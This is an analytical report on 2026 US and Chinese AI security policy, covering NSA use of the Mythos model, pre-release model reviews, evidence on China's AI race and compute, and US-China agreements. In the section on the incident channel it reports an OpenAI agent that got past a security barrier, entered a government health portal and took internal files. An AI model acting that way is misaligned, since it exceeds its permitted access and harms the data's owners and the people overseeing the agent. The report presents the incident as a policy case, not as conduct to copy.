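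Repairs also take time. A bank may update its website overnight, while a power company may have to wait months before it can shut down the equipment that needs the update. The cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, raised this problem on 22 June in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expect frontier models to transform attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They told organisations to install updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can access important ones, and admitted that none of this advice was new.

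Six named officials signed the warning, which gives it more authority than most public claims about AI and hacking. But it gives no evidence for its timeline, and CyberScoop notes that it cites no secret sources. CyberScoop also reports that the alliance expects advanced hacking abilities to become available to the general public within the year, but the statement on the NSA's website makes a weaker claim.

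An agency like the NSA also has to balance protecting American networks against breaking into foreign ones. If it finds a flaw in software that Americans and Chinese both use, it can have the flaw repaired or keep it secret and exploit it. Keeping it secret can do serious harm if the agency's tools leak. In 2017 hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used a leaked NSA tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. If a model finds many more flaws, the agency will have to make this choice far more often.

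### Why the NSA wanted Mythos

On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. The company had given the model to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. Two days later, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks, was not among the 40. The NSA, which also attacks foreign networks, therefore had access to the model while the agency with the most obvious need to find and repair flaws did not.

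*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from August, gives the fullest account of the NSA's use of the model. The NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weak points in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Officials called this use "experimental". The Pentagon still did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code.

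Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to repair the Pentagon's own systems. That argument was strong in April, when few models could match Mythos, but it has become weaker as OpenAI and others have released models with similar abilities. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". That is an exaggeration, since the NSA was breaking into foreign networks long before it had Mythos.

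In May, officials said they were close to signing a classified contract that would let the NSA keep its access. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the contract omitted the words "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic, and barred using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. One part of the Pentagon was about to give Anthropic something close to the surveillance limit that another part had punished it for seeking. But Defense One reported that month that other officials were circulating draft rules that would let the government use private technology without any outside conditions.

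In June the administration interrupted the NSA's access. Citing national security, it imposed export controls that barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had built Anthropic's newest models, from those models. Anthropic had to pull back the release of Mythos 5, and some NSA analysts learned they would lose it, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. The administration lifted the ban about two weeks after imposing it, without a public explanation.

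Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials. Axios had two sources for the NSA's use of Mythos, Defense One had two for the loss of access, and the New York Times cites current and former officials. Some of these sources may be the same people, and anyone who wanted the NSA to keep Mythos had a reason to stress how badly the agency needed it. The NSA's use of the model is fairly well established, because several outlets reported it over four months, but almost nothing is known about where the model succeeded or failed.

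Named sources can mislead too. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist quoted the remark, and it spread quickly online. The magazine's defence editor then posted that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood, and that authorised testers had used Mythos to check the security of internal networks. The correction makes the story less alarming, but it relies on an unnamed official and does not include how many systems the testers got into.

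### Testing new models before release

The government's main testing centre for frontier models had been the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the AI Law Wiki (2026). It already had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* notes. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter, arguing that CAISI's published tests had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

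By then President Trump had given the NSA the leading role. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. In August officials told companies that the reviews would also examine whether a model could help make biological weapons or break into the networks that control nuclear weapons, according to the New York Times.

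Trump dropped an earlier draft of the order in May, after his former AI adviser David Sacks and others argued that its 90-day review would help Chinese competitors. The final order calls the arrangement voluntary and says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The term fairly describes the pressure on companies, though not the law. By August they had seen the government blacklist Anthropic and then restrict its newest models with export controls, so refusing a voluntary review may have looked unwise. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to the framework.

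The White House does not plan to publish the framework the companies agreed to, and sources told Axios that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During a review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That makes the tests more realistic, but by then a company could have used the model internally for months, including for AI research.

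The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it reviews dangerous models and wants better tools for spying. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Access could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model's security. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA had or whether any company had yet shared an unreleased one. The order requires rules on how the government may use a model under review, but outsiders cannot check whether those rules stop the NSA from using a review to try out a model for spying.

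The framework leaves out open-weight models. One executive told the New York Times that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption will become harder to defend as open models approach the hacking ability of closed ones. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials at the August meeting said they were considering whether to include open models.

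The exemption is practical because the government can test an open model without permission once it is public. CAISI published an evaluation of one such model, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May. Chinese companies are also very unlikely to send their unreleased models to the NSA. But testing after release gives defenders no time to prepare before attackers can use the model, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The exemption is much harder to justify for American open-weight models, because their developers could share them early.

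### "Digital nuclear weapons"

In the speech on 30 June, Ratcliffe said it would "not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The remark followed conversations with the president's security and economic advisers. He gave no example of what such a weapon could do and spent most of the speech explaining how the CIA would adopt technology faster.

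The comparison with nuclear weapons is reasonable in one respect. Power grids, water systems and military communications all run on software, so a state that could break into most of them at will would have a frightening advantage over its rivals. But unlike the loss of a city's population in a nuclear attack, a power outage caused by a cyberattack can usually be reversed.

Unlike nuclear weapons, frontier models belong to private companies, so a government can't always count on having them. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of a dispute between the administration and the company that made it.

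Models are also far easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that knows how to design a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes years and large factories to make. A rival can imitate a model by *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that rivals can learn from publicly released models without breaching the Pentagon's systems. Restricting access makes distillation harder, but unauthorised users reached even Mythos through an outside contractor, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

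The comparison between AI models and nuclear weapons is weakest on defence. A nuclear weapon protects its owner only by threatening others, but a model can protect a hospital by finding flaws in its software before a criminal does. A treaty banning models with this skill would take a tool from defenders as well as attackers. Governments have more reason to control who gets such a model first, and to help owners of old systems fix them quickly, than to restrict every copy as they would a warhead.

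### Guessing at hidden abilities

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows that the other has the bomb. But a state that reveals how it could break into a rival's networks also shows the rival what to repair. The NSA and China's intelligence services therefore both have good reason to keep their best results secret.

American newspapers have reported that the NSA is using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, but not whether it has found any. Chinese engineers who find no intruders can't be sure there are none, so a cautious Chinese official would assume the worst and ask for a better model. American officials are in a similar position. Chinese hackers got into American power, water and communications networks during the Biden administration, in operations that American officials call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Jen Easterly, who ran CISA at the time, worries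 that AI could make such hackers more capable. Officials also fear that China may be only months from a model like Mythos.

This is a security dilemma in which defence is especially hard to tell from offence. A foreign observer might be able to distinguish a missile from a missile-defence radar, but cannot tell whether the NSA is using Mythos to repair American networks or to break into Chinese ones. The NSA is doing both. Even a purely defensive programme would look threatening, because a country that had repaired its own systems would have less to fear from a cyber war.

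Intelligence and cyber work can contribute to a race toward superintelligence even if neither government wants superintelligence, because the models are general-purpose. An agency that insists on having the best model for hacking also wants companies to keep improving models that can do AI research. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people in the administration and elsewhere answered, "What about China?" Anyone who regards losing one model as disarmament, as the former official did with Mythos, will be hard to persuade to delay the next one.

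More openness would not necessarily help. In the game-theory models, secrecy makes a careful pace harder to sustain, but rivals who learn that they are almost level may take greater risks. CAISI's published comparisons of American and Chinese AI models provide roughly that kind of information. Letting each government check that the other had kept a specific promise, such as not hacking its nuclear command networks, would be safer than publishing a general ranking. But a promise about hacking is especially hard to verify, because inspectors would need access to the networks that each side most wants to protect.

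## How far China is racing, from documents and measurements

Chinese policy documents offer little evidence that China, too, is racing toward superintelligence, as Americans usually assume when they answer calls for slower AI development with "What about China?" Several Chinese companies do aim to build AGI or superintelligence, and their best models are only months behind the American ones, but they have far fewer chips.

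### What Chinese policy documents contain

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its main AI policy in the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. The initiative sets targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. Ministries and provinces have to carry out State Council policy, so the government would probably not have told them to concentrate on factories and clinics if superintelligence were its top priority.

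The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, has even more authority and comes slightly closer to the subject. The government promises in the plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". "Explore" is a weak verb for a Chinese plan, and Transformer points out that the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. Still, the interest isn't new, as the party's Politburo had called for attention to general AI in April 2023.

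At a briefing on 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, explained how it would handle AI safety. 每经网's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) lists four priorities from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head: clearer rules, flexible regulation, shared responsibility and protection for people whom AI harms, including workers who lose their jobs. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents. None of the four priorities deals with superintelligence. They are only intentions so far, since China has no national AI law, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes.

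Another official at the briefing, Ren Zhongbao, sounded more like he was in a race when he promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in key technologies. In its proposals for the Five-Year Plan, the party had applied the same phrase to six fields, including computer chips, machine tools and advanced materials, but not AI models. China is clearly racing to make its own chips, but it would want them whether or not it was pursuing superintelligence.

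A much more alarming text appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. This warning takes up one sentence of a long essay on global governance, which also covers deepfakes, autonomous weapons and the harm that export controls do to trust between the great powers. The essay has no authority over ministries, but the party controls what *Qiushi* prints and the journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later, so it is unlikely to have been a mistake.

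Other party publications have been calmer. In *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势*, published in June in *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that AI is a tool of production and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. The editors had invited Yang and two other experts to give their own views, so the article carries less weight than the *Qiushi* essay. Chinese officials have had plenty of chances to hear about superintelligence, and ignorance therefore doesn't explain why the national plans leave it out. In January, for example, the party's newspaper, People's Daily, discussed it by name in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi.

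### What the laboratories want

Alibaba has come closest to announcing a race. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap with three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts for them, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. He called AGI only the beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Wu was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud customers, so the roadmap was partly a sales pitch, but American laboratories also mix ambition with marketing.

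DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said since 2023 that the company's aim is AGI, and in 2024 he said its problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money. Zhipu AI also says it is pursuing AGI. According to Transformer, Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that bigger language models are the way to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

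eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations because of the shortage of computing power. One of them, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. His estimate suggests that Alibaba did not expect to take the lead soon, though a company can race without expecting to win.

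### What the Chinese armed forces buy

An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of China's armed forces and defence industry. Reuters could not verify the count, but that October it reported seeing a dozen army tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour.

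Purchases are a poor measure of how much the Chinese military uses AI, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and it can download them without telling anyone. Chinese military researchers had already done this with Meta's Llama, an American model. The tenders are good evidence that the Chinese military is adopting AI, as the Pentagon is, but not that China is racing to build superintelligence.

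### How researchers measure the lag in months

In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the lag varying between four and fourteen months. To make such an estimate, researchers first have to compare models that took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by giving every model an ability, C, and every test a difficulty, D. A model's expected score on a test is

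1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model as able as the test is difficult should get half the marks. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores, and the lag is the time since an American model first had the ability that the best Chinese model has now. The same lag means a wider gap in ability when progress is faster.

Chinese commentators tend to stress recent successes. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, points out that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. Zhou also notes that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity test, and concludes that the gap keeps narrowing. The results are impressive, especially for models that anyone can download, but a model can score highest on one specialised test and still be well behind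 overall.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has three, from August, September and November 2026, and that the latest scores well above its best public model. China's lag behind American laboratories is therefore probably longer than the public figures suggest, unless Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models that are equally strong.

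### Counting chips from above

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, worked this out for Epoch AI mostly from satellite photographs. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on a building show how much power the machines inside can use. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone with too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. The four remaining buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Coloured "ghosts" in some images showed that fans were turning, and three buildings were in operation.

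Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that about 76% of the rack space is occupied. These assumptions give an estimate of about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. To compare these with American chips, Epoch divides the number of operations each chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also does. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, and the whole site counts as 81,000 H100s.

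The true number could easily be between 36,000 and 141,000, or roughly 3–12% of Colossus 2. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure. Nvidia's B200 performs more than three times as many operations per second as the 910C but moves data to and from memory only about twice as fast, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese chips therefore compare better on tasks that depend on memory, such as answering questions about very long documents.

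One site can't represent a country, but chip production shows a similar gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip and find that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China far exceeds supply.

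China looks much stronger in a comparison of electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Their figures include data centres that aren't used for AI, and they warn that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid construction of power stations. The added power would let China run less efficient chips in larger numbers, if it can get them.

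### Why a short lag can coexist with a large gap in chips

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year because researchers find better methods. If it falls by a factor of g each year and the leader has R times the follower's computing power, the follower can match the leader's present ability after ln R / ln g years, even without new chips.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Lag if the leader has 14 times as much | Lag if the leader has 25 times as much |
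|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 29 months | 35 months |
| 16-fold | 11 months | 14 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 9 months |

The threefold figure is Genewein and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives the highest estimate, though its readers argued over whether even 16-fold was too high. Catching up usually takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower already knows what is possible, can read published research, and can train its models on the leader's answers. So a seven-month lag would be unsurprising near the bottom of the table. But a follower that depends on copying will find it much harder to overtake the leader, because once it catches up, it has nobody ahead of it to copy.

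In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another reason not to infer too much from chips. He said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders had generally guessed too high. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes both pretraining and the later stages of training, though a reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

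Horinger's chips could in theory perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. If they averaged 30% of that speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days. Colossus 2 would need less than two days. By this measure, China has enough chips to train many of the models that were at the frontier in 2026. In practice, training at Horinger would take longer because its buildings are some distance apart, the site serves many customers, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

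However, laboratories also use chips for work other than training, and one with a fourteenth of the computing power can run far fewer experiments and serve far fewer people. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

If outsiders overestimated the computing behind Claude, they could easily be wrong about DeepSeek too. That is a reason to be less confident that the shortage of chips will keep China far behind, or that a moratorium could be enforced by watching only the largest data centres.

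### What export controls have done

American export controls seem to have reduced the number of chips China has much more than the quality of its best models. They deny Huawei access to the most advanced factories and to much of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte to rise from nearly threefold now to about ninefold, so the overall advantage would shrink only by about half.

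The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further, claiming that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's production even if it increased its own a hundredfold by 2027. This is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate. If Huawei made a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would bring it to four times Nvidia's original output, so the claim could hold only if Nvidia grew more than eightfold. The Council's point about exports is stronger. It calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide as much computing power as about 37 sites like Horinger.

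Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026) cites an estimate that they have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s this year and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is twelve times Horinger's total, and none of these chips would appear in satellite photographs of China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's data centres at about 1.7 million. But rented chips would be a poor basis for a secret national project, because the foreign owner can see who is using them and cut off access.

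The controls may also have encouraged the efficiency that keeps the lag short. Yang argues in *Hongqi Wengao* that the restrictions could free China from the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. Yang may be presenting a constraint as an advantage, since the same article admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

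### Adoption or a hidden race

On one reading, China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. The most authoritative documents and much of what the government has done support this. Transformer finds no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Chinese laboratories also give away many of their best models, which helps them win users but would be strange in a race for a decisive strategic advantage. A study cited in 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) found that Chinese open models received 17.1% of worldwide downloads over a year, compared with 15.8% for American ones.

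Another reading is that China is hiding a race or preparing for one. A secret programme would not appear in published plans. China's leaders decided to develop nuclear weapons in 1955 and tested the first in 1964, without announcing the project in between. China may also have left its chips scattered among companies because it has too few for a national project. If so, it might start one when Huawei's production improves. A country that was behind and wanted the leading country to slow down might also call for international cooperation, as China does. If the government did decide to race, Alibaba and DeepSeek already have the staff and the ambition.

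The evidence fits the first reading better today, but much of it would look the same in the early stages of a race. More chips, power stations and engineers would help China with either goal. Even a successful search for hidden data centres might come too late. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Cottier and Bye. On the assumptions used for Horinger, a tenth of these chips could perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks. Outside estimates are far too rough to show that a tenth were missing.

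An order for companies to hand over their chips to a single project would be much better evidence of a race, because it would hurt the wide adoption that China says it wants. So would a sudden decision by several laboratories to stop releasing their best models, particularly if they gave up sales by doing so. Researchers' behaviour might reveal a race even earlier. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Chinese AI researchers still publish a great deal. If many of them suddenly stopped and left their companies for an unnamed employer, it would be hard to explain as part of a plan for wide adoption. A halt in publishing alone would be weaker evidence, since American laboratories have stopped publishing much of their best work, mostly to keep it from competitors.

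## What the US and Chinese governments did in 2026

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so it is better documented than much of what followed. The agreement did not require either country to change its forces, and neither had said it wanted machines to launch its missiles. Neither can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. The two governments had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but a chronology by China's state broadcaster CCTV lists no further talks until 2026.

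The US and Chinese governments showed little restraint in 2026, in the sense of giving up something they wanted and could have had, but they did set up ways to discuss it. Only two of their AI commitments were put in writing by both governments.

| Commitment | Who announced it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in writing, September | The leaders discussed AI again in November |
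| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing, September | It may be running, but its rules are not public |
| Sharing methods of testing models | The US Treasury secretary, in a speech, November | No published results |
| Joint guardrails | President Trump, November | No published details |
| Human involvement in military decisions | The US Treasury secretary, in an interview, November | No published details |

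### The September summit in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prepared the AI part of the summit with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China's commerce ministry called these talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva.

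After the summit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is to take place by November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms all of this. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

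*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. This detail appears only in the American version, and Xinhua went on calling the technology AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not deal with AI far more capable than people. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with other agreements that only one side has announced.

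Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. CCTV reported that in June an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security barrier, found its own way into a government health portal and took internal files. OpenAI publicly apologised in late September. It is unclear whether Washington would have to use the channel if an American company's agent did this to a Chinese ministry. Washington might not know about the intrusion, because the company would probably find out first.

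Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood the channel was already running, but he was not speaking for either government. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

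The channel could still be useful. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to know whether China was behind a cyberattack. A quick message from Beijing might have helped them decide, though Beijing would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. Such a message would be easier to judge if the two governments had already exchanged technical evidence about smaller incidents and learned how far to trust each other's reports.

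### The November talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the meeting, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some guardrails were needed. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported the wording as "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported it as "minimum guardrails". Trump gave no details that would show whether the difference matters.

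Bessent announced the military agreement on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. Under the first, people must always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Under the second, "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. A drone that chose and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. The first is also close to the limit on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping in its contract.

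Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains neither version. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi may well have agreed to it in conversation, since it goes only somewhat further than the Lima understanding, but other governments can't easily hold China to a promise it hasn't published. By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

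Even a published rule might not prevent the most likely mistakes. In September CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. According to CCTV's summary, an officer checked the report at the last moment and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. If the officer hadn't checked, the boarding would still have satisfied Bessent's rule, because a person wrote the report and other people would have given the order.

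The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the meeting. The new rules also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, an important source of their computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The chip rules will probably affect what either country can build more than anything else the two governments did that week.

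### President Trump's statements

In early September, Trump said in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

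Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. According to Xinhua, he said in that day's talks that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. This is a Chinese paraphrase of his remarks, but the US government announced the dialogue and the incident channel the next day.

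In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, the day he discussed guardrails with Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports his warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

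Trump therefore changed his position on AI's dangers much more than on regulation. In September he dismissed the gravest risk and thought existing law was enough, but by November he accepted that AI had dangers that the US and China should manage together. He opposed regulation throughout, and he would accept guardrails only if America kept up with China. A guardrail that really slowed American companies would probably not meet that condition unless China accepted it too.

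### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Clayton as its leader, but *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he shares the job with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The other members include the vice president; Bessent; Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks; and Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

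The task force's mandate is to coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and ordinary Americans benefit. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Within 120 days it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. As of early December, the task force had not yet reported.

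The task force could recommend anything from new safety rules to a larger programme to beat China, but its membership gives little reason to expect strict rules. Sacks had opposed a longer government review of new models. In the week before the announcement, AI companies had also signed a voluntary accord to largely police themselves. The task force's report would be most useful if it explained how the government would respond to a company breaking that accord.

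### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason, which is generally hostile to regulation, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. This objection is serious if current models already have any of the listed traits, but supporters of a pause could reply that the bill is meant to stop development before superintelligence.

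The bill has almost no chance of becoming law soon. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. If a later Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban might attract more votes, but it would be hard to define. AI already does a good deal of AI research, so a strict definition would stop current work, though a loose one might stop very little.

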